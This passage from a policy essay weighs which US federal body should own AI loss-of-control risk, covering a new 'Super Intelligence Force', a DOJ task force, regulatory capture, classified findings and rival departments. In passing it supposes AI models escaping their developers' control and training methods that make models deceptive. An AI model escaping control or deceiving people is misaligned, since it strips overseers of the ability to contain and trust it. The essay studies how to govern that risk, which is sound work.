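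Clayton has said that, for now, the government would enforce the law on AI through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. Prosecutors could use the task force to pursue someone who stole a model, but it is less suited to cases where a lawful company's model escapes by itself.

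By the six marks, the Super Intelligence Force is a coordinator. It has a named official, Clayton, and Michael's committee may produce the start of a response plan. But its mission is to coordinate AI policy in general, and control is one of many subjects it covers. The White House has announced no budget or testing facilities for it, and its leaders all have other full-time jobs. The group will expire after 120 days unless Trump extends it.

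The Force could still lead to one agency being made responsible for loss of control. If it recommends giving an agency a permanent mission and asks Congress for the money and powers to carry that out, the Force will have done more about loss of control than any earlier federal body. If it mainly asks companies to keep the promises in the Accord, the government will be able to complain about the next escape but will still depend on the company to contain it.

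### Arguments against a single owner

Part of the difficulty is that an agency with sole responsibility for loss of control would depend on a few companies for information and staff, and might come to see the danger as they do. The FAA had far more engineers than CAISI has testers, yet it left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. A small group of officials can also easily come from one industry. In the Force, Kupor had been a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael had been an executive at Uber, though their careers do not show that they favour AI companies.

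Dividing the work among several agencies reduces the risk that a company will sway its regulator, because the company would have to influence all of them at once. Nguyen similarly argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. But dividing the work also makes it easier for each agency to assume that another is watching, so one responsible agency with outside reviewers might be safer than several without them.

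Secrecy is a particular worry if the intelligence agencies take the lead. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that they have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. They could contribute knowledge of foreign threats and experience with classified tests. But if they found that a training method made models deceptive, they might classify the finding, and other companies would keep using the method. Much of the work on control does not involve weapons secrets, so the responsible agency could publish it by default and classify only what would help an attacker. Accident investigators already publish their findings so that others can avoid the same hazards.

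Departments may also fight over the job. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Force as having to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Giving the job to one department might make the fight worse, since the others would have little reason to lend their experts. But leaving it unassigned gives every faction a reason to keep fighting. A president can limit the damage by deciding, before the next emergency, who handles which part.

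The best reason to wait before making an agency responsible is that nobody yet understands the risk well. Agencies tend to keep the priorities they start with, as US nuclear planners did when they studied blast and neglected fire. If Congress had created an agency for loss of control in 2023, it might have designed it around licences for large training runs and missed the danger from many AI agents acting together. Nguyen expects security officials to worry mostly about whether AI can produce classified insights, while the companies' own measures would include how controllable their systems are. If he is right, a security agency could neglect loss of control even after Congress made it responsible.

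Waiting also leaves the government knowing less about a risk, because it learns about risks largely by paying people to study them. Congress can keep the mission open to change by defining loss of control in general terms, requiring a review every two years and ending the programme on a fixed date unless it votes to continue. Hawley and Blumenthal's seven-year limit is one such end date, though it is long given how quickly AI changes.
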